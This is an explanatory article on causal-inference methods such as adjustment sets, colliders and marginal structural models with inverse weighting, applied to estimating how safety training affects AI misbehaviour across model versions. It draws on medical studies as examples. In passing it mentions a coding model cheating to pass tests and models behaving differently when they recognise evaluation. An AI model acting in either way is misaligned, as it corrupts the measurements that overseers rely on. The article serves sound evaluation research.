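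Such a collider could in principle reverse the ranking of two models. In a calculation with assumed probabilities, a model with a true faithfulness of 45% scored 50.4% on its correct answers, while one with 70% scored only 30.8%. But this example assumed that faithful reasoning without a shortcut has only a 0.1% chance of reaching the right answer. When Pan and Pan raised that probability to 10%, reversals almost disappeared, so such a reversal seems unlikely in practice.

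In this study, editing a problem could not affect whether the model had already solved the original, so the 7.4 points reflect a change in which problems count. Comparing versions adds a difficulty, because training changes which problems each version solves. In an invented example, a test has 500 easy, 300 medium and 200 hard items. Two versions behave identically on every item, misbehaving on 2% of the easy ones, 10% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones, so both have an overall rate of 8%. The old version solves only the easy items, while the new one also solves the medium ones. If an analyst counts only the items each version got right, the rate is 2% for the old version and 5% for the new one, only because the new version solves more problems.

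Comparing only the items that *both* versions solved would fix this example, but the result would apply only to easy items. This method would also fail if misbehaviour can produce correct answers. A coding model may cheat to pass a test it would otherwise have failed, so cheating is overrepresented among its passes. It is safer to choose the items before the intervention, for example those that the base model solves, and count every later attempt at them. The developer should not reuse the base model's original answers in the comparison, since some were right by luck, as Nadkarni and colleagues found in their retraining experiments.

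### Which adjustments are valid

Given a causal graph, there are exact rules for which variables an analyst can adjust for. The best known is the back-door criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993. As Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, state it, a set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if

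- Z contains no descendant of the treatment, which means nothing that the treatment affects, directly or through other variables
- Z blocks every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment

Holding a variable constant blocks any path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. Holding a descendant of a collider constant can open a path too. If Z satisfies the criterion, the effect follows from

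P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

The analyst compares treated and untreated units that share the same value of Z, then averages the results, weighting each by how common that value is in the whole population.

Final capability fails the first condition if the intervention affects it, but that condition is stricter than necessary. Shpitser and colleagues imagine a study of a drug's short-term effects in which patients later start to abuse alcohol. The drug may influence the drinking, but the drinking comes too late to affect the outcome, so adjusting for it does no harm.

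They therefore give a complete criterion, which identifies every valid set. Z is valid for estimating the total effect if

- Z contains no variable that lies on a causal path from treatment to outcome, and no descendant of such a variable
- Z blocks every non-causal path between treatment and outcome

"Complete" means that if a set fails either condition, adjusting for it gives a wrong answer in at least one causal model with the same graph. The adjustment may still work in other models with that graph, but the graph alone can't guarantee it.

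The first condition rules out a set of variables that Perković and colleagues call the forbidden set. This set includes mediators and their descendants, which carry information about the mediators. A benchmark score, for example, does not cause a model to misbehave, but it is still unsafe to adjust for because it measures an underlying capability that is a mediator. Versions with equal scores tend to have similar capability, so adjusting for the score partly holds capability constant, with the same two faults as before.

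Shpitser and colleagues prove that if any valid adjustment set exists, the analyst can remove every descendant of the treatment from it, and the remaining variables will satisfy the back-door criterion. An analyst who wants the total effect of one intervention therefore never needs to adjust for something the intervention may have changed. This rule does not extend to a series of interventions that a developer chooses in response to earlier tests.

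Variables that come before the intervention can also cause trouble. Perković and colleagues point out that in observational data, even adjusting for one of these can open a path through a collider. Suppose a company under public scrutiny is more likely both to add safety training and to prepare its base model for a famous benchmark. Better data also raises the base model's score on that benchmark, and separately reduces misbehaviour. The resulting path is

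safety training ← scrutiny → benchmark score ← data quality → behaviour

If this is the only non-causal path, the raw comparison is unbiased, because the collider in the middle blocks the path. Adjusting for the benchmark score would introduce bias. This can't happen in a randomised trial, because no arrow points into the treatment.

### One release as a graph

An invented release shows how the rules work together. The developer looks at the previous version's benchmark score and uses it to decide how much compute to spend on pretraining and how much attention to give safety. After pretraining, the developer runs the same benchmark on the new base model and decides whether to include the safety intervention. The arrows are:

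- previous version's score → pretraining compute and safety intervention
- pretraining compute → base model
- base model → base-model score, final capability and behaviour
- base-model score → safety intervention
- safety intervention → final capability, answer length, evaluation awareness and behaviour
- final capability → final capability score, answer length, evaluation awareness and behaviour
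- answer length → behaviour
- evaluation awareness → behaviour

"Base model" stands for everything about the base model that matters later, including the quality of its data, and nobody measures all of it.

Two arrows point into the safety intervention, from the previous version's score and from the base-model score, so every back-door path begins with one of them. Adjusting for the base-model score blocks the paths that begin there. It leaves open the path

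safety intervention ← previous version's score → compute → base model → behaviour

The analyst can block this path by also adjusting for either the previous version's score or compute. Adjusting for both of these but not the base-model score would not be enough.

A single benchmark score can stand in for the whole base model here because the developer saw only that score when deciding on the intervention. This holds even though the score measures capability imperfectly and does not measure many other properties of the model. If staff had also tried out the base model and added safety data because something about it worried them, the graph would need an arrow from the base model straight to the intervention, and no set of the measured variables would be valid for adjustment. A record of what the developer knew at the time of the decision may therefore be more useful to an analyst than a better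 benchmark.

For the total effect of the intervention, the variables have these roles:

| Variable | Role in this graph | Adjust for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous version's score | Influences the intervention and, through compute, the base model | Yes, unless adjusting for compute |
| Base-model score | Influences the intervention and reflects the base model | Yes |
| Pretraining compute | Links the previous version's score to the base model | Yes, unless adjusting for the previous version's score |
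| Final capability score | Measures a mediator | No |
| Answer length | Mediator, also affected by capability | No |
| Evaluation awareness | Mediator, also affected by capability | No |

If safety training makes answers shorter, and shorter answers contain less harmful content, that reduction is part of the training's effect. Adjusting for answer length would remove it from the estimate, although an analyst may want to adjust because a longer answer gives a grader more text in which to find something wrong. Setting the same length limit for every version before testing instead changes the test conditions, and the analyst can then measure the total effect under those conditions.

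Evaluation awareness is harder to leave unadjusted, because an improvement that appears only when a model recognises a test has little value. But discarding every run in which the model writes that it may be in a test can leave the old and new versions with different mixtures of tests. The old version might notice only crude tests, while the new one notices realistic tests of serious misbehaviour. Montgomery and colleagues criticise a close equivalent in experiments on people, in which researchers drop participants who guess the purpose of the study. Even if researchers drop the same share of participants from each group, they may be dropping different kinds of people.

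Adjusting for awareness in a regression wouldn't neatly remove the awareness path either. Shimokawa analyses a graph in which the treatment affects one mediator, which affects a second, and both affect the outcome. Adjusting for the second mediator distorts the path through the first, though it appears to leave that path intact, because the second mediator carries information about the first. This happens even with no unmeasured common causes. In the release graph, evaluation awareness carries information about capability in the same way.

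### Choosing the more precise set

The release graph has two minimal valid sets, the base-model score with the previous version's score and the base-model score with compute. Both give the right answer on average, but one can be more precise. Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2019), in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment*, study this choice for linear models. In large samples, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to

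(variance of Y that A and Z leave unexplained) / (variance of A that Z leaves unexplained)

A good adjustment variable predicts the outcome well but the treatment poorly. Adding a direct cause of the outcome to a valid adjustment set, or removing a direct cause of the treatment from it, never makes the estimate less precise as long as the set remains valid.

Estimates from different valid adjustment sets can differ considerably in variance. Henckel and colleagues drew six random models from one small graph. In the first, adjusting for the treatment's direct causes, a common and always valid choice, gave a variance of 5.38. The best set gave 0.94, so an analyst using the direct causes would need nearly six times as much data for the same precision.

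Their rule for comparing adjustment sets applies to the release graph. Adjusting for the base-model score and compute gives an estimate at least as precise as adjusting for the base-model score and the previous version's score, however strong the individual effects are. Compute carries more information than the previous version's score about the base model and less about the developer's decision. Adding the previous version's score to the base-model score and compute can only reduce precision.

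These results apply to large samples. With ten versions, adjusting for even a good variable can reduce precision overall, because the analyst must estimate another coefficient from very few data points.

The choice is simpler in a randomised trial, because adjusting for more pre-treatment variables can only improve large-sample precision, as Henckel and colleagues show. If every run forks from one checkpoint, the base-model score is the same for all of them, so adjusting for it has no effect. Adjusting for the score becomes useful when the trial includes several base models. If pretraining data explained half of the variance between runs, as in Chang and colleagues' rough estimate for small models, adjusting for it in a large trial would roughly halve the variance of the estimated effect, as would doubling the number of runs.

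### When the score was measured

Three variables in the release graph are scores on the same benchmark and might all be labelled "capability" in a spreadsheet. Adjusting for the previous version's score and the base-model score helps remove confounding, but adjusting for the final capability score creates bias.

In the regression example, suppose the developer also ran the benchmark before the intervention, so that the early score reflects data quality U plus some noise of its own. Adjusting for the early score gives −2, the correct total effect, and is more precise than the raw comparison if the early score helps to predict behaviour. Adjusting for the final score gives −1. Adjusting for the improvement from the early score to the final one is no better, because the intervention affects that too.

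Timing can also change the role of the other variables. Pretraining compute is spent before the intervention, but total training compute includes the safety training. Evaluation awareness is a mediator if researchers measure it in the finished model, but a pre-treatment variable if they measure it in the checkpoint where safety training started.

Whether a score is pre-treatment depends on which weights the developer tests, not on when the test is run. A developer who saved the base model can run a new benchmark on it a year after the release and still obtain a pre-treatment score. Researchers who study people can't do this, and they face a dilemma about when to measure. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this dilemma. Questions asked before the treatment may change how participants react to it, while answers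 collected afterwards may reflect the treatment. Testing a saved checkpoint does not change its weights, so developers can largely avoid the dilemma, provided the test questions don't end up in later training data.

However, a score that the developer obtains later can't replace the one that influenced the decision. In the release graph, the analyst needs the base-model score that the developer saw.

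People outside the company may have only the final score. Rosenbaum argues that adjusting for a post-treatment variable can sometimes be advisable in observational studies, because leaving it out may be worse. One case is when the variable is a plausible substitute for an important pre-treatment variable that nobody observed. His example is using pupils' test scores from the second year of high school in place of scores from before high school. Another case is when treated and untreated groups differ greatly on something that the treatment should hardly affect. For example, if versions with safety training scored far higher in chemistry, their base models probably differed.

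In both cases Rosenbaum recommends checking how the conclusion changes under a range of assumptions about the treatment's effect on the substitute variable. Suppose an outsider assumes that the final score equals the unseen base-model score plus α for versions with the intervention, and that the base-model score would have been enough to remove confounding. In a linear model, the total effect is then

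b + αc

where b and c are the regression's coefficients on the intervention and the final score. If both coefficients are −1, the estimated total effect is −1 point when α is 0, −2 when α is 1, and −3 when α is 2. If the intervention lowered capability by one unit, so that α is −1, the estimate is zero. The outsider therefore needs some evidence of what the safety training did to capability, perhaps from retraining a smaller open model, before the regression can show whether the training reduced misbehaviour at all.

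## What if developers choose each intervention in response to earlier tests?

When a developer intervenes repeatedly and looks at test results in between, the result of one intervention helps to cause the next. An analyst may then need to adjust for something an earlier intervention may have changed, despite the rule that this is never necessary.

### One score, two roles

Suppose a developer trains a model in two stages. A₀ is 1 if the first stage includes a safety intervention and 0 if it doesn't. The developer then tests the checkpoint, records a capability score L, and uses the score to decide whether to include another safety intervention, A₁, in the second stage. Finally, researchers measure the behaviour rate Y. An unmeasured cause U, say the quality of the training data, raises the score and also reduces misbehaviour. The arrows are:

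- first intervention → score and behaviour
- data quality → score and behaviour
- score → second intervention
- second intervention → behaviour

To find the effect of the second intervention, the analyst has to adjust for the score. Otherwise this back-door path stays open:

second intervention ← score ← data quality → behaviour

Models with high scores are more likely to get the second intervention and to have had good data, so the intervention's estimated effect includes the effect of the data.

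To estimate the effect of the first intervention, the analyst has to leave the score out of the regression. Part of that effect may run along the path first intervention → score → second intervention → behaviour, and holding the score constant blocks this path. It also opens the path first intervention → score ← data quality → behaviour, on which the score is a collider. A regression with both interventions must either include the score or leave it out, so it is likely to get at least one of the effects wrong.

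Epidemiologists call this situation treatment-confounder feedback. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) gives an example from intensive care. A patient receives fluids, which raise their blood pressure, and the new blood pressure influences whether doctors give a drug to raise it further. Blood pressure is therefore a mediator of the fluids' effect and a confounder of the drug's effect.

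### 4,000 invented training runs

A made-up example shows how large the errors can be. Suppose a developer trains 4,000 small models and flips a coin for each to decide whether it gets the first safety intervention. Each model's data is equally likely to be good or poor, independently of the coin flip. The first intervention raises the chance of a high score from 20% to 40% with poor data and from 60% to 80% with good data.

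The developer worries more about capable models, so it gives the second intervention to 80% of the runs with high scores and 20% of the runs with low ones. The misbehaviour rate is then

Y = 0.40 − 0.20U − 0.10A₁

where U is 1 for good data. Good data removes 20 percentage points of misbehaviour and the second intervention removes 10. The first intervention isn't in the equation at all. It can affect behaviour only by changing the score and, through the score, the developer's decision.

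If every proportion comes out exactly as expected, the runs look like this:

| First intervention | Score | Runs | Share with good data | Misbehaviour without second intervention | Misbehaviour with second intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Low | 1,200 | 33% | 33.3% | 23.3% |
| No | High | 800 | 75% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Yes | Low | 800 | 25% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Yes | High | 1,200 | 67% | 26.7% | 16.7% |

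The analyst can see every column except the one for data quality.

A crude comparison overstates the second intervention's benefit. The misbehavior rate is 17.6% in the 2,000 runs with the intervention and 32.4% in the 2,000 without it, a difference of −14.8 percentage points, when the true effect is −10. The extra 4.8 points arise because the data was good in 62% of the runs with the intervention and 38% of the runs without it.

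Adjusting for the score fixes this, and the second intervention lowers misbehaviour by exactly 10 points in every row of the table. But the first intervention now looks harmful. Among low-scoring runs without the second intervention, misbehaviour is 35.0% with the first intervention and 33.3% without it. The gap is also 1.7 points among high-scoring runs and among runs that got the second intervention. The score is a collider here, so adjusting for it mixes the effect of poor data into the estimate for the first intervention.

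Dropping the score from the regression while keeping both interventions is no better. The first intervention then appears to add 0.6 points and the second to remove 14.9. Because the second intervention depends on the score, holding that intervention constant also partly holds the score constant.

### Weighting instead of holding constant

The statistician James Robins developed several methods for this problem from the 1980s onwards. The one that spread most easily came from *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000). This method leaves the confounder out of the regression and uses it to calculate a weight for each patient.

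Their example has a single treatment decision. Of 400 patients with a risk factor, 360 received the treatment and 40 did not. Each treated patient in this group had a 90% chance of treatment and gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Each untreated patient had a 10% chance of going untreated and gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. After weighting, the treated and untreated patients each count as 400. Half of the 100 patients without the risk factor received the treatment, so all 100 get a weight of 2.

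Weighting creates what Robins and colleagues call a pseudo-population, in which treatment is unrelated to the risk factor, so treated and untreated patients can be compared directly. The difference in their outcomes was 40 points in the raw data and 32 points after weighting, and 32 is correct if there is no other confounder.

With two decisions, the weight is one over the probability of the whole sequence that a run received:

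w = 1 / [P(A₀) × P(A₁ | A₀, L)]

Each probability is for what actually happened in that run. If the developer had also looked at any information before choosing the first intervention, P(A₀) would need to be conditional on it.

In the invented example, P(A₀) is one half for every run, so dividing by it doubles every weight and it can be dropped. Runs in which the developer acted as the score suggested get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and runs in which it did the opposite get 1/0.2 = 5. Of the 1,200 runs with a low score and no first intervention, the developer gave the second intervention to 240, which count as 240 × 5 = 1,200, and withheld it from 960, which count as 960 × 1.25 = 1,200. Weighting also makes the two groups equal in size in each of the other rows.

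The weighted misbehaviour rate with neither intervention is then

(1,200 × 33.3% + 800 × 25.0%) / 2,000 = 30%

and the rate with only the first intervention is

(800 × 35.0% + 1,200 × 26.7%) / 2,000 = 30%

so the first intervention has no effect when the second is absent. With the second intervention, both rates are 20%. Weighting recovers the true effects of 0 and −10 points, even though the analyst never saw the data quality.

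Weighting works because it preserves the first intervention's effect on the scores. Runs with the first intervention still score higher on average than runs without it. Weighting only removes the score's influence on the choice of the second intervention, and that influence caused the confounding.

Half of the pseudo-population comes from the 800 runs in which the developer went against the score. If the developer had always followed the score, there would be no such runs to weight up. That would be a failure of positivity, which can also occur in milder forms.

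### The model behind the weights

A marginal structural model describes what the weighted data should look like. For two interventions, the simplest version is

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = θ₀ + θ₁a₀ + θ₂a₁

Here Y(a₀, a₁) is the behaviour rate that would result if the developer set the first intervention to a₀ and the second to a₁, regardless of the score. θ₀ is the average rate with neither intervention, θ₁ is the effect of the first, and θ₂ is the effect of the second. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (Chen and Shpitser, 2026) uses the same two-stage model and notes that the effect of both interventions together is θ₁ + θ₂. In the example, θ₀ is 0.30, θ₁ is 0 and θ₂ is −0.10.

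The model is "marginal" because it describes averages over all runs, not averages among runs with a particular score. "Structural" is an older term, common in economics, for models of potential outcomes. The equation looks like an ordinary regression, and the analyst can fit it with standard software that accepts weights. But the standard errors need a correction, and Robins and colleagues warn against using the default ones from most weighted regression programs.

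Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, write that people often confuse the model with the weighting. The model is an assumption about how the potential outcomes relate to each other. Weighting is one way to estimate them, and an analyst can use weights without such a model, as with the four weighted rates in the invented example.

A model is useful because the number of training plans grows quickly. Two yes-or-no interventions give four plans, but six give 64, and few of those would have enough runs to estimate an average. The equation above uses three parameters instead of four by assuming that the two effects add up. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests this assumption may be wrong for training changes. Adding a term θ₃a₀a₁ lets the effects interact. The model then has four parameters for four averages, so it places no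 restriction on them.

A wrong statistical model can give wrong estimates even when the weights are perfect. Shinozaki and Suzuki built an example of 15,000 people in which the first exposure lowers risk by 14 percentage points and the second by 4. A model that forced the two effects to be equal estimated a reduction of 9 points for each. An analyst who modelled five rounds of safety training as "number of rounds" would also be assuming that every round has the same effect.

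Their example also shows that standard methods can be badly wrong with only two decisions. Having both exposures instead of neither actually reduces risk from 66% to 48%, but in the raw data risk rises from 39% to 51%. Ordinary adjustment for the intermediate variable gives 59% in both cases, so the exposures seem to have no effect. Weighting gives the correct 66% and 48%.

Robins's g-formula of 1986 also gives the right answer, and comparing it with ordinary adjustment makes the mistake easier to see. Both take the average outcome at each score and then average over the scores:

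- ordinary adjustment: Σₗ E[Y | a₀, l, a₁] P(l)
- g-formula: Σₗ E[Y | a₀, l, a₁] P(l | a₀)

Ordinary adjustment uses the same mix of scores for every training plan, while the g-formula uses the mix that results from including or omitting the first intervention. In the 4,000 runs, 50% of scores are high overall, with 40% high without the first intervention and 60% with it. Ordinary adjustment therefore compares 29.2% with 30.8% and again gives a harm of 1.7 points, but the g-formula gives 30% in both arms.

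### Stabilised weights

Weights multiply over successive decisions and can become enormous. Robins and colleagues therefore recommend stabilised weights, which put another probability in the numerator:

sw = [P(A₀) × P(A₁ | A₀)] / [P(A₀) × P(A₁ | A₀, L)]

The numerator is the probability of the same sequence, calculated without using the score. If the score didn't influence the developer's choices, the two probabilities would be equal and every run would have a weight of 1.

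In the invented example, 44% of runs without the first intervention and 56% of runs with it receive the second. A high-scoring run with neither intervention gets a stabilised weight of 0.56/0.2 = 2.8. The stabilised weights are 0.55, 0.7, 2.2 or 2.8 and average 1 across all runs. They give the same three θ values as before.

Stabilising makes no difference when the model has a parameter for every average. With a simpler model, it generally makes the estimates less variable, and the benefit can be large when there are many decisions.

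### The zidovudine study

The method's best-known application was published alongside the paper that introduced it. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, studied whether zidovudine (AZT), an early HIV drug, helped men with HIV live longer. The feedback involved the CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys. Men with low counts were more likely to die and more likely to start zidovudine, and zidovudine affected their later counts.

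The data came from a study that enrolled gay and bisexual men in four American metropolitan areas between 1984 and 1991 and asked them to return for tests every six months. Hernán and colleagues analysed 2,178 HIV-positive men who had no AIDS-defining illness and were not on antiretroviral drugs at the start. Half the men were followed for at least 69 months. By the end, 1,296 had started zidovudine and 750 had died.

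The researchers divided the data into 143,194 months of individual follow-up. For each month, they estimated the probability that a man who had not yet started the drug would start it, given his latest CD4 count, other blood tests, symptoms and illnesses. They multiplied these probabilities to get the probability of each man's treatment history. They assumed that nobody stopped the drug after starting it.

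The ratio is the death rate on zidovudine divided by the death rate off it. A ratio above 1 means that men on the drug died at a higher rate.

| Analysis | Mortality rate ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Adjusted for measurements at the start | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Also adjusted for the latest measurements, in an ordinary regression | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
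| Adjusted for the latest measurements by weighting | 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Without adjustment, the drug appears to more than triple the death rate, because doctors gave it to sicker men. Adjusting for health at the start of the study lowers the ratio only to 2.3, which is still confounded because many men started the drug later, after their health had declined.

Including the latest measurements in the regression gives an estimate of 0.4, which makes the drug look better than the weighted analysis does. Hernán and colleagues say this estimate can't be interpreted causally as either the drug's overall effect or its direct effect. Later measurements partly reflect earlier treatment, and they share unmeasured causes with death, such as how many bone marrow stem cells a man had at the start.

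The weighted estimate of 0.7 suggests that the drug reduced deaths, but nobody knows the true effect in these men, so we can't confirm that weighting gave the right answer. The change from 2.3 to 0.7 shows how much the conclusion depends on what happened after the study began. The accuracy of the weighted estimate depends on how well the study recorded why men began treatment.

Two years into the study, the probability of a man's observed treatment history ranged from 0.2% to 94%. Ordinary weights therefore ranged from about 1 to 500, so one man could count as 500. Stabilised weights for the same month ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. The estimated ratio was similar with ordinary weights (0.76) and stabilised weights (0.74). But the interval with ordinary weights was 0.54 to 1.05, which includes 1, or no effect, while the interval with stabilised weights was 0.57 to 0.96.

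Hernán and Robins, two of the study's three authors, later became more critical of such ratios. A death rate in the fifth year includes only men who survived the first four, and treatment affects who survives. They imagine a treatment that kills every high-risk patient early and does nothing to the rest. The treated group then contains only low-risk survivors, so its later death rate is lower than the untreated group's and the treatment looks protective. They now prefer to compare the share of people still alive at a fixed time. Measuring a behaviour rate in every finished model avoids this problem, provided the developer finishes every run.

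### Abandoned runs

Developers don't finish every run and may abandon a checkpoint that tests badly. Medical studies have the same problem when patients drop out. Robins and colleagues treat dropping out as one more decision in the sequence and weight for it too. If a developer abandons half of its low-scoring runs, each remaining low-scoring run counts twice. Each run's final weight is its treatment weight multiplied by its dropout weight.

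This works only if the recorded scores explain which runs the developer abandoned. If staff dropped runs because the models seemed unpleasant to talk to, the surviving low-scoring runs differ from the abandoned ones in ways the recorded scores don't capture.

### Which way ordinary adjustment errs

In the zidovudine study, ordinary adjustment exaggerated the drug's benefit compared with weighting. Fewell, Hernán and colleagues (2004), in *Controlling for time-dependent confounding using marginal structural models*, found the opposite for methotrexate, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. They followed 1,240 patients, whose disability scores influenced whether they got the drug. The scores then fell once patients took it. Ordinary adjustment gave a mortality ratio of 0.56, a smaller benefit than the 0.43 from weighting.

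The intervals for those two estimates overlap heavily (0.38 to 0.82 and 0.24 to 0.75), so the difference between them could be due to chance. But there is no general reason to expect ordinary adjustment to underestimate the effect, so an analyst of training runs can't assume that an estimate adjusted for later test scores is a lower bound.

### Fixed plans and the developer's rule

In the 4,000 runs, the first intervention has no effect if the second is set to the same value in both arms. Shinozaki and Suzuki call this kind of comparison a controlled direct effect. The first intervention does have a *total* effect when the developer follows the usual rule. It raises the share of high scores from 40% to 60%, which raises the share of runs that get the second intervention from 44% to 56%. That 12-point increase reduces misbehaviour by 12% × 10 = 1.2 points.

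The analyst can estimate this effect without weighting because a coin flip determined which runs got the first intervention. The comparison is between the 2,000 runs that got it (24.4% misbehaviour) and the 2,000 that did not (25.6%).

Both answers are correct, and which one to use depends on the developer's plans. If the developer intends to keep its rule, the first intervention reduces misbehaviour by 1.2 points. If it intends to give the second intervention to every model, the first has no effect, and misbehaviour falls to 20%. The first intervention helped only because it raised scores, which prompted the developer to use the second intervention, something it could have done anyway.

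The equation for E[Y(a₀, a₁)] describes only fixed plans, such as "always include the second intervention". Fewell and colleagues point out that an analyst can estimate the effects of fixed plans from data in which doctors followed a changing rule. The weights make that possible here. They also say that marginal structural models can't estimate the effect of a rule such as "treat when the score reaches 10". Shinozaki and Suzuki describe later versions of the models that can estimate such effects under stronger assumptions.

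A developer might also want to know whether the second intervention works better on AI models that scored low after the first. A marginal structural model can include variables measured before the first intervention, but Robins and colleagues show that it can't include an interaction with a score measured after it. They recommend structural nested models for that question. For the last decision in a sequence, the developer can also answer it with a table like the one above, by comparing runs with the same history and score.

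An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Chen and Shpitser construct a randomised treatment that helps when some background variable is above average and harms when it is below. Its average effect is zero, so the marginal structural model shows no effect. The model could likewise show no effect for a safety intervention that works on one kind of base model and backfires on another.

### What the method assumes

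The weighted estimates are correct in large samples under four conditions, besides a correct marginal structural model:

- Consistency: if a run received the plan (a₀, a₁), its observed behaviour rate equals Y(a₀, a₁), which again requires each intervention to be well defined.
- No unmeasured confounding of either decision: among runs with the same recorded history, the developer's choice has nothing to do with how the model would behave under each plan.
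- Positivity: for every history that occurs, each choice had some chance of being made.
- A correct weight model: the estimated probabilities of the developer's choices are right.

As with a single intervention, the analyst needs to measure everything the developer used to make each decision, but not every cause of behaviour. In the 4,000 runs, the developer used only the score.

No test on the data can confirm that there is no hidden confounding. Hernán and colleagues acknowledge that in practice this assumption would never be exactly true for doctors and patients. Developers could come closer to meeting it than doctors, because a company can write down its decision rule in advance and log what staff saw. Analysts can also calculate how strong hidden confounding would need to be to overturn a result. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings*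 (2026) extends one such calculation to sequences of treatments.

Positivity has to hold at every stage. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* defines positivity as a nonzero probability of each treatment for every combination of past treatments and measurements that occurs in the population.

The weight model is easy in the invented example because the probabilities of 80% and 20% are known. In historical records, the analyst has to estimate them, usually with a logistic regression. Shinozaki and Suzuki tested what happens if that regression is slightly wrong. In their example of 15,000 people, the intermediate variable's influence on the second exposure depended on the first exposure, but they left this interaction out of the weight model. The estimated effects were −11.9 and −4.5 points, while the true effects were −14 and −4.

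That tolerable-looking error came from a marginal structural model that correctly assumed no interaction between the exposures on the additive scale. A more flexible model was also correct, but with the same faulty weights, it made the second exposure appear to raise risk by 1.4 points in people without the first exposure and lower it by 8.9 points in people with it. The true effect was a 4-point reduction in both groups. An analyst could easily have published the difference as a real interaction between the exposures.

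Statisticians have since looked for weights that depend less on getting this regression right. *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (2026) describes methods that choose weights to balance the measured history between treatment groups, rather than to predict treatment as well as possible. These methods can reduce the error from a wrong weight model, although the weights in the method the paper discusses are still products of one probability per decision. Doubly robust methods add a model of the outcome. Shinozaki and Suzuki note that these methods can reduce the bias from a wrong weight model but not from a wrong marginal structural model.

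A developer can avoid estimating the probabilities by setting them itself. It could use the test score to set the probability of an intervention and then decide at random with that probability, as in the 4,000 runs. Most models would still get the training that staff thought best for them, and the analyst would know every weight exactly. This would also rule out unmeasured confounding, because the final choice would be random. The design would give worse results than following the rule every time only to the extent that the rule was right.

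### Has anyone applied this to AI versions?

No published study appears to have fitted a marginal structural model to successive versions of an AI model. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none, though one could exist elsewhere or inside a company.

The nearest case is *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which compares OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4. The study states that it can't separate gains in capability from changes in how OpenAI trained the models, since outsiders can't run controlled training experiments on a company's models. It reports little net progress at GPT-4o and a jump at GPT-4.1, but doesn't attribute these changes to any training decision. That seems right, because weighting would have required the probability of each training decision, and the study had no record of the decisions. Its comparison of Claude versions is incomplete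 because the Claude 3 models were no longer available.

Other work on language models avoids the problem by studying one change at a time. For example, Pope and colleagues compare a model before and after a single known intervention, so they have no sequence of decisions to weight.

The method works outside medicine when there are enough separate histories. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) applies it to simulated phishing emails that an employer sent to its staff. The treatment is whether an employee clicked on one fake email, and the outcome is what the employee did with the next. Stabilised weights account for each person's earlier record, which may influence their responses to both emails.

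Such a study includes many employees, and the zidovudine study included 2,178 men, but a company's public releases form a single history in which each version builds on lessons from the last. Researchers therefore can't compare the company with another developer that was in the same position and chose differently, and they can't estimate how likely each choice was.

A company's internal training runs are a better candidate. A large developer may fine-tune hundreds of small models in a year, testing them along the way and changing the training in response. If it logged the scores, the choices and the reasons, an analyst could treat each run like a patient in a medical study. The number of different training changes would complicate the analysis, but a scoring rule by Chen and Shpitser might help. It selects which candidate treatments to include in a marginal structural model by rewarding fit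 to the weighted data and penalising extra parameters. They prove that it selects the right treatments given enough data, but have tested it only in simulations.

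## When does weighting fail, and how wrong could the answer be?

Weighting works only if the developer sometimes goes against the score, as in one in five of the 4,000 invented runs. If a developer instead adds safety training to every model that scores 70 or more on a benchmark and to no model that scores less, there are no high-scoring models without the training. The weight for such a model would be 1/0, which is undefined.

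### Rules without exceptions

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity. A release threshold violates deterministic positivity because the rule makes one choice impossible, so collecting more runs doesn't help. Medical guidelines create the same problem. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of stroke patients who reach the hospital more than 24 hours after the stroke. As a rule they can't get clot-dissolving drugs, so hospital records can't show how the drugs would affect them.

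Weighting has a stochastic failure when both choices were possible but, by chance, one never occurred. Suppose a developer follows the score 95% of the time and trains 40 models, half with high scores and half with low ones. There is a 59% chance that the developer never departs from the score in at least one of the halves, a problem that more runs would solve.

A regression still produces an estimate when positivity fails, which makes the failure easy to miss. It fits a line to the untreated models that scored below 70 and extends that line to scores that no untreated model had. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* warns that such extrapolation can produce unstable or misleading effect estimates. It also notes that an analyst can check positivity directly in the data, unlike consistency or the absence of hidden confounding.

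A sharp threshold still allows a narrower comparison. If the threshold is 70, models that score 69 and 71 are nearly alike, so a jump in behaviour at 70 estimates the effect of the training on models near the threshold. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It needs many models close to the threshold, and it gives little information about the effect on a model that scores 90.

### How many runs the weights leave

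Positivity can hold and still leave very little information. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965:

(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each run. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) interprets it as the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally precise estimate. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) prefers it to the variance of the weights, which is hard to interpret on its own.

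If 4,000 runs are split evenly between high and low scores, and the developer follows the score with probability p, the formula reduces to 4 × 4,000 × p(1 − p):

| How often the developer follows the score | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 5 | 2,560 |
| 95% | 20 | 760 |
| 99% | 100 | 158 |
| 100% | 1/0 | Undefined |

At 95%, the standard error is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if the developer had flipped a coin.

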